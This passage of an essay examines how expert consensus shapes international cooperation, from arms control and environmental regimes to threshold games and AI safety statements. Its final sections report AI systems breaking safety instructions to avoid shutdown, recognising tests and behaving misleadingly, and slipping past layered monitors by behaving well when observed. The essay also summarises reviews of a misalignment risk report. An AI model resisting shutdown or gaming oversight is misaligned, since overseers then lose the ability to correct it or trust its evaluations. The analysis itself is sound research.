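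For coordination to follow, experts' shared beliefs must also imply that states should act together. In talks on international commodity agreements, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. Haas acknowledged that states have often reacted differently to the same agreed evidence. Two of the studies he cites compare how pairs of countries regulated the same pesticides.

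The journal issue that Haas introduced examined seven expert groups, two of which did not fully meet his definition.

| Subject | What the study reported about the experts |
|---|---|
| Trade in services | They framed the issues before governments negotiated |
| Nuclear arms control | They framed the issues before governments negotiated |
| Whaling | They framed the issues and proposed specific policies |
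| Ozone | They framed the issues and proposed specific policies |
| Food aid | Their beliefs changed, and the study linked this to reforms |
| Banking rules | They resembled an epistemic community but differed from one in some respects |
| Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War | They could agree only on matters removed from political conflict |

The economic settlement shows the clearest limit of the theory. If experts can agree only where politicians are not fighting, their agreement may be a sign that governments were already close to a deal. To test for this, Haas recommended comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after its involvement. He also recommended identifying realistic outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out.

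He suggested identifying members of a community that works with mathematical models by checking whether their models use the same key variables and equations. The American and Soviet seismologists of 1959 used different formulas for the same explosions, so by that test they did not belong to one community.

The theory concerns experts' influence and does not assume they are right. Haas warned that shared beliefs can have serious unintended consequences, citing Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War. Van Evera argued that European military leaders widely believed the attacker would have the advantage. Such a belief gives each country a reason to strike early, so rivals who share it become more dangerous to each other.

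### How an American idea reached Moscow

Most of the journal issue dealt with trade, finance and the environment. The exception was *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992), which argued that American strategists and scientists developed the idea of nuclear arms control and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to base their expectations about one on theory and modeling. This gave unusual authority to the people who built the theories and models.

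The theory's central idea was stability. If a country fears that a surprise attack could destroy its missiles, it has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. Each side is therefore safer if the other's missiles can survive an attack, and defending cities against missiles may be dangerous because it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. According to a historian Adler quotes, most American military officers found this reasoning odd because it seemed to mean they should not aim at Soviet missiles or defend American cities.

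Adler describes an evolutionary process in which experts produce new ideas, a government selects some, and those spread and take hold. The experts included economists, physicists and staff of the RAND Corporation. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, and a revised edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. Several of the experts had already advised President Eisenhower. Jerome Wiesner, staff director of a 1957 government study of American defences, wrote that the work convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. Under Kennedy and Johnson, members of the group held government posts, and the American government eventually based its negotiations with Moscow on their ideas.

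The evidence that these ideas spread to the Soviet Union consists mostly of contacts and timing. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts thought that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, two American scientists presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. Soviet authors published many articles on possible changes in military doctrine in 1964 and 1965, although one scholar Adler cites dates the change itself to late 1966. The Soviet premier still defended missile shields in 1967, five years before the two governments agreed to limit them.

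This sequence is consistent with persuasion but does not prove it. Adler's sources on Soviet thinking include a book by Georgi Arbatov and a personal communication from Andrei Kokoshin, both Soviet specialists on the United States, who may have overestimated the influence of experts like themselves. Adler also lists other Soviet motives for signing. Soviet leaders worried about the American lead in technology and wanted recognition as an equal, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. They could also expect to improve their position in weapons that the agreements did not restrict.

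These motives explain why the Soviet Union wanted an agreement, but they explain less well why it accepted one that limited defences. Adler's argument explains that choice more convincingly, because the theory of stability gave a reason to treat a defensive weapon as a threat.

Purpose is harder to agree on than facts, and the American supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not all want the same thing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival as three distinct aims that people bring to arms control talks. It argues, with the ABM Treaty as its main example, that successful agreements have served several aims at once because nobody could agree on one. Adler partly anticipated this objection. He described his community as a collection of factions with some common ground, and noted that scientists who favoured disarmament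 had accepted arms control as a temporary measure. But if such a loose alliance counts as an epistemic community, the shared values and policy aim in Haas's definition do less to distinguish one from an ordinary coalition.

The treaty also did not settle what arms control was for. The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. The historian James Cameron writes that Schelling and many other theorists thought arms control had moved away from its basic aim of strategic stability.

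### Experts as one side in a bargain

Sebenius, who had spent three years on the American delegation to the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, objected that the theory of epistemic communities contained almost no theory of bargaining. He preferred to see such a community as a natural coalition of "believers", who mainly want a policy adopted rather than to gain materially from it. They try to recruit enough supporters to put the policy into effect, while opponents try to assemble a coalition large enough to block it.

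On this view, experts matter because they change which agreements both sides think they could accept. Suppose one government insists on at least eight inspections a year and its rival will allow at most five, so no number satisfies both. If experts convince the first government that four inspections would deter cheating, both could accept four or five. The finding makes a deal possible, but the governments still have to bargain over the number. A different finding could move them further apart. If new data persuaded the first government that it needed twelve inspections, the gap would grow from three to seven.

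Sebenius also pointed out that a deal experts agree on may not be the best one available. Bank regulators from different countries resolved their conflict over common capital standards, but other arrangements might have served them all better. A consensus can end a dispute by focusing everyone on one solution, even those who would have gained more from another.

He still thought the theory partly explained what the parties to a negotiation wanted, and that it was right to stress perceptions and learning. Haas thought experts differ from other coalitions because members of an epistemic community are reluctant to support a policy on grounds they do not accept, while an ordinary coalition partner may not mind why the policy wins. This difference is hard to observe when the experts' reasons and their political interests favor the same policy.

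That difficulty is greater if governments pick experts who already agree with them. A president who wants a treaty can appoint advisers who think it can be verified, and a historian may then credit them with a decision the president had already made. Haas accepted that this happens but argued that experts appointed for political reasons may still push policy towards goals their patrons did not intend. He also gave examples of specialists who resisted pressure, including atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stood by their findings on ozone even though these went against their company's immediate economic interests.

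Those examples show that experts can be independent, but independent experts may still have little influence. President Truman, for example, overruled the independent American advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The strongest evidence for Haas would be a government that appointed experts to support one policy, received unwelcome advice and changed its policy.

### When more research prolongs a dispute

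New research can give each side more to argue with. At the 1959 test ban talks, new recordings and a new theory of evasion gave the delegations more to disagree about, and each could choose real data that suited its government. Susskind, in *Environmental Diplomacy*, warns that adversary science, in which each side uses its own experts to support its position, undermines trust. He also questions whether epistemic communities of scientists exist.

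Haas thought that intense argument among specialists could produce a new consensus, and that their beliefs could become more accurate over time. Seismologists eventually agreed on how to tell explosions from earthquakes, but too late for the 1963 treaty. A consensus that comes later is little help to negotiators who have to decide now, especially if opponents can demand another study whenever the last one is favourable.

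Governments do not always have to wait for experts to agree. Susskind recommends contingent agreements, whose terms depend on what happens later, and Sebenius noted that parties with different forecasts can both gain from them. Suppose one government expects 100 suspicious earthquakes a year and needs at least eight inspections, while its rival expects 20 and will allow no more than three. They cannot agree on a fixed number, but both can accept a rule to inspect one event in ten, because the first government would then expect ten inspections and the second would expect two.

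The two sides would still need a method they both trusted for counting suspicious events. At least one of them would also be wrong about the number, and might try to leave the agreement once it found out. In 1960 the United States proposed a similar arrangement, in which a fixed share of unidentified events would be inspected, and Soviet negotiators rejected it.

### Scoring environmental regimes

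Researchers who want more than a handful of cases have mainly studied international environmental regimes, the sets of principles, rules and procedures that states build around a shared problem, usually with a treaty at the centre. Miles and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, compared fourteen regimes using case histories and quantitative analysis. According to *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a later review chapter, Miles and colleagues expected some problems to be easier to solve ("benign") and others harder ("malign") because of how states' interests and power were arranged.

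Miles and colleagues found that the regimes did better than their model predicted. The effective ones included those on ozone, Pacific tuna fishing and dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea. The regime that ended dumping in the North Sea was also effective, but the one for controlling pollution from land into the same sea had mixed results. Many of the same governments faced both problems, so general scientific ability or goodwill is unlikely to explain the difference. Pollution from land comes from many farms, towns and factories, while dumping involves a limited number of ships.

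Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined the results of two large projects, the Oslo-Seattle Project and the International Regimes Database. A pattern that appears in both is less likely to result from one research team's choices. They concluded that regimes clearly make a difference. A handbook chapter, *Effectiveness*, likewise reports that most regimes studied had some effect on the problems they addressed. It groups the explanations under two headings, the nature of the problem and the regime's ability to solve it.

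The political scientist Ronald Mitchell argued that researchers knew enough to move from asking whether particular agreements had any influence to asking which had more, and why. Judging the effect of expert consensus requires answering the second question, which is much harder. Evidence that agreements work does not show that they work because of expert consensus. In a separate review of the field, Young was cautiously optimistic about how much more researchers could learn, despite the limitations of their methods.

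### Why a correlation can mislead

Scientists may find it easier to agree about problems that are easier for governments to solve. The invented figures below describe 200 regimes in which expert consensus has no effect. Regimes for easy problems succeed 80% of the time and regimes for hard problems 20% of the time, whether or not the experts agree.

| Type of problem | Successes with expert consensus | Successes without it |
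|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Hard | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

The bottom row alone gives the misleading impression that consensus more than doubles the chance of success. Comparing only problems of similar difficulty removes this error, but it takes many cases. If researchers classify regimes by three yes-or-no factors, such as consensus, type of problem and whether a powerful state leads, there are eight possible combinations, and fourteen regimes would average fewer than two for each. Researchers can get more observations by dividing a regime into phases or separate rules, but these observations are not independent, because the same governments and scientists take part in several of them.

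Separating easy from hard problems can also hide an effect of expertise. In 1989 engineers judged much deeper cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals feasible than American studies had ten years earlier. A researcher who scores the ozone problem as easy may be recording the result of the engineers' work. Comparing it only with other easy problems would then miss the engineers' part in making it easier. To avoid this, researchers would have to score the problem as it looked before the experts reported, without being influenced by the outcome.

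Cooperation can produce knowledge as well as result from it. Dugoua's comparison of patents suggests that the Montreal Protocol prompted much of the research on substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. A database that gives the ozone regime one high score for knowledge and another for success cannot show which came first. Yearly scores would help, but they could still mislead, because governments that expect an agreement may start paying for research before they sign it.

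The problems these regimes address are not a random sample of those that states might have tackled together. A study of how well existing regimes work also leaves out failed negotiations, which matter just as much for learning whether expert agreement helps rivals reach a deal. We can learn little about arms control from environmental regimes, because in arms control a government may fear that inspectors will help its enemies, and a hidden violation could decide a war. The proposed protocol for checking the ban on biological weapons would be a useful test on both counts, but governments never adopted it, so it would not appear in a database of existing regimes even if the database covered security.

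## Laboratory games and survey experiments

Researchers cannot easily use treaty databases to separate the effect of expert agreement from the difficulty of the problem. They can separate the two in experiments by giving several groups the same problem and varying only what the groups know about it. In most of the relevant games, players must work together to avoid a disaster, and only some groups know how much joint effort is enough. Survey experiments have tested whether members of the public change their minds when they hear what experts agree on.

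### Poker chips and a disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student had money to buy up to 20 poker chips, which represented efforts to avoid a disaster. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every player lost €15.

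In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In another, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. The others saw both, but neither was binding.

An equal share of 150 chips is 15 each, which costs €6. If the other nine students buy their shares, a student who buys none saves €6 but gives up the €0.75 that the missing chips would have paid and loses €15 in the disaster. The students are therefore in a coordination game, in which each does best by contributing if the others do, and by buying nothing if nobody else contributes, because one student cannot reach the threshold alone.

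When the threshold is uncertain, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player (1% of €15). With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group, but an expensive chip costs its buyer €1. The group gains from every chip up to 200, while each player gains by leaving the expensive ones to others, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

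In two other versions, the wheel determined the size of the loss, from €10 to €20. Ten groups played each of the four versions.

| What the players did not know | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77.2 |
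| Threshold and size of the loss | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 79.9 |

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster. With an uncertain one, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance. Those four also failed, because the wheel set the threshold above their totals. Both failures with a known threshold happened because one student in the group bought far fewer chips than pledged, so a single defector could cause disaster even when the group knew the threshold.

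Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference because it did not change anyone's best choice. Skipping an equal share saved a student €5.25 after subtracting the lost payments, but even the smallest possible loss was €10. If the result holds outside the game, experts do not have to agree on how bad a disaster would be, as long as they agree that it would be clearly worse than the cost of avoiding it.

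The students also used their pledges differently. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged more in total but bought about half of what they pledged, and 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had made their pledges to encourage others to contribute. The theory predicted that they would buy nothing, but about a third of them bought exactly ten chips, the number they could get cheaply.

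### How narrow the uncertainty must be

Experts can rarely say exactly where a dangerous threshold lies, so it matters how much uncertainty about it people can face and still cooperate. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that limit for their game and tested the prediction with groups of ten students.

Suppose everyone plans to buy enough chips to reach the top of the possible range, where the group is safe. A student who skips one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is the price minus the €0.05 payment. If the range is *R* chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which costs the student €15/*R* in expectation. The student gains nothing by skipping the chip as long as 15/*R* is at least 0.95, which holds when *R* is at most 15.8. Players should therefore be able to cooperate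 when the range is 10 chips wide, but not when it is 20.

| Possible thresholds | Prediction | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Cooperate | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Cooperate | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Fail | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Fail | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Fail | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation did break down between widths of 10 and 20 chips. With the narrowest range, the six groups that were not certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance of success. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures, so they probably come from the same groups and do not count as a second confirmation.

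The limit of 15.8 chips depends on the stakes. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, the limit would have been 100 chips, and groups could in theory have cooperated even with the widest range. Groups can cooperate despite more expert uncertainty about where a danger starts when the disaster would cost much more than preventing it. Neither experiment used a loss above €20, so neither tested this prediction.

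A cheaper remedy would have the same effect. If an expensive chip had cost €0.20, skipping it would have saved only €0.15, and the limit would again have been 100 chips. This lower price is the game's closest equivalent to a finding that a safety approach works at a bearable cost. By this arithmetic, such a finding could make cooperation possible even if nobody learned more about the threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that science could narrow the uncertainty enough, and recommended that climate negotiators change governments' incentives directly, for example with trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty.

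### A warning halfway through

In real negotiations, better information usually arrives after governments have started to act. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation with 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six. Each player had $40, could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, and saw what the others gave. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

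Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, some of the groups that had been given the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it by 70% or 90%.

| What the group knew in the second half | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
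| Between $0 and $240 | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Between $84 and $156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Between $108 and $132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The second-to-last column measures success by the number of groups that reached $120, the middle of every range. The last column shows the odds of success, calculated from each group's own range.

The 70% reduction had no clear effect on either measure. With the 90% reduction, seven groups reached $120 instead of three, but a gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if the warning had no effect. On the other measure, the chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, which could also be luck. There is much stronger evidence that the narrow warning made people give more in the second half. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would probably have confirmed the effect on success too.

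Even the groups with the narrow warning took a large risk that they could have avoided for $2 more per player. Contributions of $20 each would reach the middle of the range, while $22 each, or $132 in total, would have made the group safe. Only two of the ten groups gave that much. A precise estimate seems to have helped the players agree on a number, but they chose the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster.

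### When safety costs more

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), the same researchers varied how much the players had to give up. They recruited 750 adults online and put them into 150 groups of five, with 25 groups in each version of the game. Each player had 40 tokens, so reaching a threshold of 100 would take half of the group's tokens and reaching 150 would take three-quarters.

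All the groups that knew the threshold was 100 reached it, but only 64% of those that knew it was 150 did. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not be enough when reaching the threshold requires more from the group. The result matters for feasibility judgements because the groups that failed knew exactly how to avoid the disaster.

Uncertainty about the higher threshold reduced contributions, as it usually does. Only 28% of groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 gave 150 tokens. At the lower threshold, groups that faced a range of 50 to 150 gave about as much as those that knew the threshold was 100. Eighty per cent of the uncertain groups reached 100 tokens, compared with all of the groups that knew the threshold, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

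The researchers attribute the result to this range being narrower than in earlier repeated games. According to their model, the best joint plan for a group facing this range was to give about 119 tokens, more than the 100 needed when the threshold was known. Players concerned only with their own payoffs would have given less, but the groups mostly behaved as if they were following the joint plan. Threshold uncertainty therefore does not always prevent cooperation. Cooperation may have collapsed almost completely in the poker chip game partly because the game had only one round, so players could not respond to what others did.

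Some groups started with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was higher, either between 135 and 165 or between 145 and 155. They quickly gave more, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150 tokens, not significantly more than among the groups that had expected a high threshold from the beginning. They had little room to catch up, because five players could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 50 by then had to give the maximum in every remaining round to reach 150.

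### Odds that nobody knows

The players knew that the wheel gave every number in the range the same chance. Experts often cannot state the odds so exactly, or they disagree about them. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues compared known odds with unknown ones. Every group succeeded when its members knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold generally made success less likely, especially when the players did not know the odds either. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

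This suggests that experts could help rivals by agreeing on how uncertain they are, even if they cannot reduce the uncertainty. The American and Soviet scientists at the 1959 test ban talks could not agree even on how uncertain they were.

In these games, the researchers also gave players the information for free. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) built a computer model in which individuals can pay to learn the threshold and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Groups avoid disaster more often when the information is cheap, but less often when it is expensive. The information helps a player only in deciding whether to contribute, so it is never worth more to that player than the cost of a contribution. Sharing it with the whole group makes cooperation possible at lower levels of risk.

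In the model, groups succeed as often as before when individuals pass information through a network with random errors, but less often when some sources deliberately spread false information. Success falls most when those sources have many connections, and cooperation nearly collapses if the attack is large enough. Individuals who pay to learn the truth keep the false information from spreading far. If governments behave similarly, each would benefit from having specialists who can check a rival's claims, though real governments have more complicated motives than these simulated players.

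Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which players could pay to learn an uncertain threshold privately. Groups reached the threshold more often when players had this option, and more often still when they could see who had bought the information. Knowing that others are informed may therefore help, even if they do not reveal what they learned.

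### Telling the public what scientists agree on

A government that accepts its experts' advice may still need voters and legislators to support an agreement. Many studies have tested whether people's views change when they learn that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international test, with 10,527 participants. Before seeing any message, participants underestimated the scientists' agreement by an average of 12 percentage points, with a gap of about 21 points in the Chinese sample and 8 in the German one.

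The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a message about the 97% agreement, a longer message adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, or an unrelated message. They reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column of the table converts each *d* into the share of the comparison group that would score below the average reader of the 97% message, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, this share would be 50%.

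| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | Average reader scores above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected people's estimates of what scientists think, but it had less effect on their own beliefs and almost none on what they wanted governments to do. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on support for public action runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so any direct effect is probably very small. Adding that experts consider climate change a crisis did not increase worry or support further.

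The message also worked for people who did not already agree with it. Participants on the political right and those who trusted climate scientists less corrected their estimates by more, mainly because they had started further from the truth. But the participants were volunteers recruited online, 68% had a university degree, and the national samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. The study is therefore better evidence about the average effect than about differences between countries.

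An earlier American experiment had a more hopeful result. According to *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, people who learned of the consensus became more convinced and more worried, which in turn raised their support for action. The two findings are compatible if this indirect effect is small. The American evidence that these changes raised support is weaker than the evidence that the message caused them, because researchers can randomly decide who reads a message but not who becomes more worried. Something else could have raised both worry and support in the same people.

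Experts may persuade the public more easily when they endorse a treaty than when they agree on the facts behind it. For the survey experiments in *Epistemic Communities and Public Support for the Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, Maliniak, Parajon and Powers told participants how many experts supported the 2015 agreement. Public support rose with expert support, and there were signs that the experts' field mattered too. Someone who learns that humans cause climate change still has to decide whether a particular treaty is a good response, whereas an endorsement gives the experts' answer to that question. A finding that inspectors could detect cheating falls between the two, because it removes one objection to a treaty without recommending it.

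Agreements can also change public opinion. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, found that Americans were much more willing to support limits on emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though countries set their own voluntary targets under it. In real cases where experts, the public and governments all come to agree, public support that appears to follow from a scientific consensus may therefore be partly a response to the treaty.

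### Messages about AI

Research on how messages about AI risk affect the public has mostly tested which dangers worry people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of several themes with 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This is discouraging for campaigners who want public pressure for a treaty on superintelligence, but respondents were not told what specialists agree on.

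*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The paper cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

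The 96% figure is weak evidence of persuasion, because people who attend such a talk may already be worried, and there was no comparison group of people who stayed away. The audience also heard a debate rather than a report of broad agreement. Neither study tested the effect of telling people that specialists had found a workable way to make AI safe or to verify a treaty, and such news could have the opposite effect to a warning. A voter who hears it might support an agreement to require the solution, or might stop worrying and see no need for an agreement.

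### From players to governments

The threshold games leave out the rivalry of a technology race. Every player gains from every contribution and nobody profits from another player's loss, so players are tempted only to let others pay, not to get ahead of them. The games are therefore closer to the ozone negotiations than to the test ban talks.

Laboratory games also remove the need for verification. In the repeated games, each player sees exactly what the others have given after each round, whereas governments often argue about whether they could detect a violation. Players also have good reason to trust the stated odds, because the researchers running the game have no stake in who wins. Findings about a rival's weapons rarely come from such a neutral source.

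Most of the games varied what people knew about where a danger lay but did not vary the remedy. Chips and tokens always worked as promised, so no group had to decide whether to trust a safety method that might fail. The experiment with 750 adults comes closest to testing the effect of cost, but it made avoiding disaster more expensive by raising the threshold. It did not test what happens when an expert finds that a method is cheaper than rivals had thought.

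The players in these experiments are students and online volunteers who play for small sums and represent only themselves, whereas governments have advisers, years to negotiate and domestic opponents, and the costs of an agreement fall on them unequally. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their results resemble the climate talks, where countries agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged less than that would require. Unequal costs and domestic politics would also explain that gap. A closer test for dangerous technologies would have two teams compete for a prize, give each team its own experts, and vary whether those experts agree that a safer method works and what it costs.

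## What AI experts agree on about safety

Many AI specialists think the most advanced systems could do great harm, and the main international assessments find that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent it. Specialists from rival countries have also agreed on what to research. But none of their joint documents identifies a safety approach that works without imposing too great a burden, and identifying one is what could change a negotiation between rivals.

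*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But 68% thought a good outcome from superhuman AI was more likely than a bad one, so many of these optimists probably wanted that higher priority too. The researchers answered in late 2023, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work on their own, and their opinions may have changed since.

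### Four attempts at a joint text

Smaller groups have discussed the evidence and agreed on a text, which a survey cannot do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran et al., 2026) reviewed the research on general-purpose AI for governments that had met at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2025) came out of a conference in April 2025. Chinese and Western scientists have issued statements after each of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises. The newest text, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, appeared in July 2026.

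| Text | Who took part | How they agreed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser | The experts had full discretion over the content | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards |
| Singapore Consensus | Over 100 people from universities, companies and governments | Discussion at a conference, then a text that stays open to revision | Research priorities |
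| IDAIS statements | Senior scientists from China and the West | Individuals signed | Extreme risks, red lines and cooperation |
| United Nations panel report | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | "Broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point | Evidence on opportunities and risks outside the military |

These four confirmations are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, led the first report, co-chairs the UN panel and takes part in the International Dialogues. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, worked on the first report and sits on the panel. The panel's report also cites the first report for several of its points about governance, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either decide before the evidence is good enough or wait until it may be too late.

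The Singapore Consensus had the widest range of participants from industry and government, and probably the easiest task. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by its hosts, reports that experts from 11 countries took part. They sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, the aim was to find research areas that experts broadly agree are valuable. Scientists can agree that a problem deserves funding while expecting opposite results, so a list of priorities doesn't show much about whether any method will succeed.

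The International Dialogues come closest to Haas's idea of an epistemic community, because their members agree on what causes the danger and want governments to act on it together. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, such as not copying or improving themselves without human approval and not helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they urged governments to make the red lines verifiable and to invest in AI that is safe by design, which implies that they did not think such AI existed yet. Some of the field's most respected figures have signed the Dialogues' statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who signed in Beijing and Venice.

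People who accept an invitation to talk about extreme risks are more likely than their colleagues to believe in them, so the statements cannot show what most Chinese or Western specialists think. They do show that senior scientists on both sides can sign the same text. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, which it credits with influencing the partial test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and other agreements. This may overstate Pugwash's influence, at least on missile defence, where the evidence of Western influence on Soviet thinking is mostly circumstantial.

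### No method that experts call reliable

The United Nations panel, whose members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and may then behave in ways that make the results misleading.

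Bengio and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect safeguards, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But if a model can tell when it is being observed and behaves well only then, the same actions may get past every safeguard, and the combined failure rate could be as high as one in ten. A panel that agreed on the quality of each safeguard would still have to judge how likely they were to fail together.

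Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe in summer 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases this argument on eight claims. It considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and thinks it very unlikely that severe misalignment is widespread in a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being unable or unwilling to do great harm.

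In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

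The review was fairly brief, and its only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions. Their criticisms are more believable because reviewers who need a company's permission to publish might be expected to favour it.

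If AI models are judged safe mainly because they are weak, that judgement has to be reassessed as they improve, and often if they improve quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after Anthropic gave METR much more access, examined the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate is rough, since METR's staff disagreed among themselves and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish.

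### "Broad scientific consensus" as a legal test

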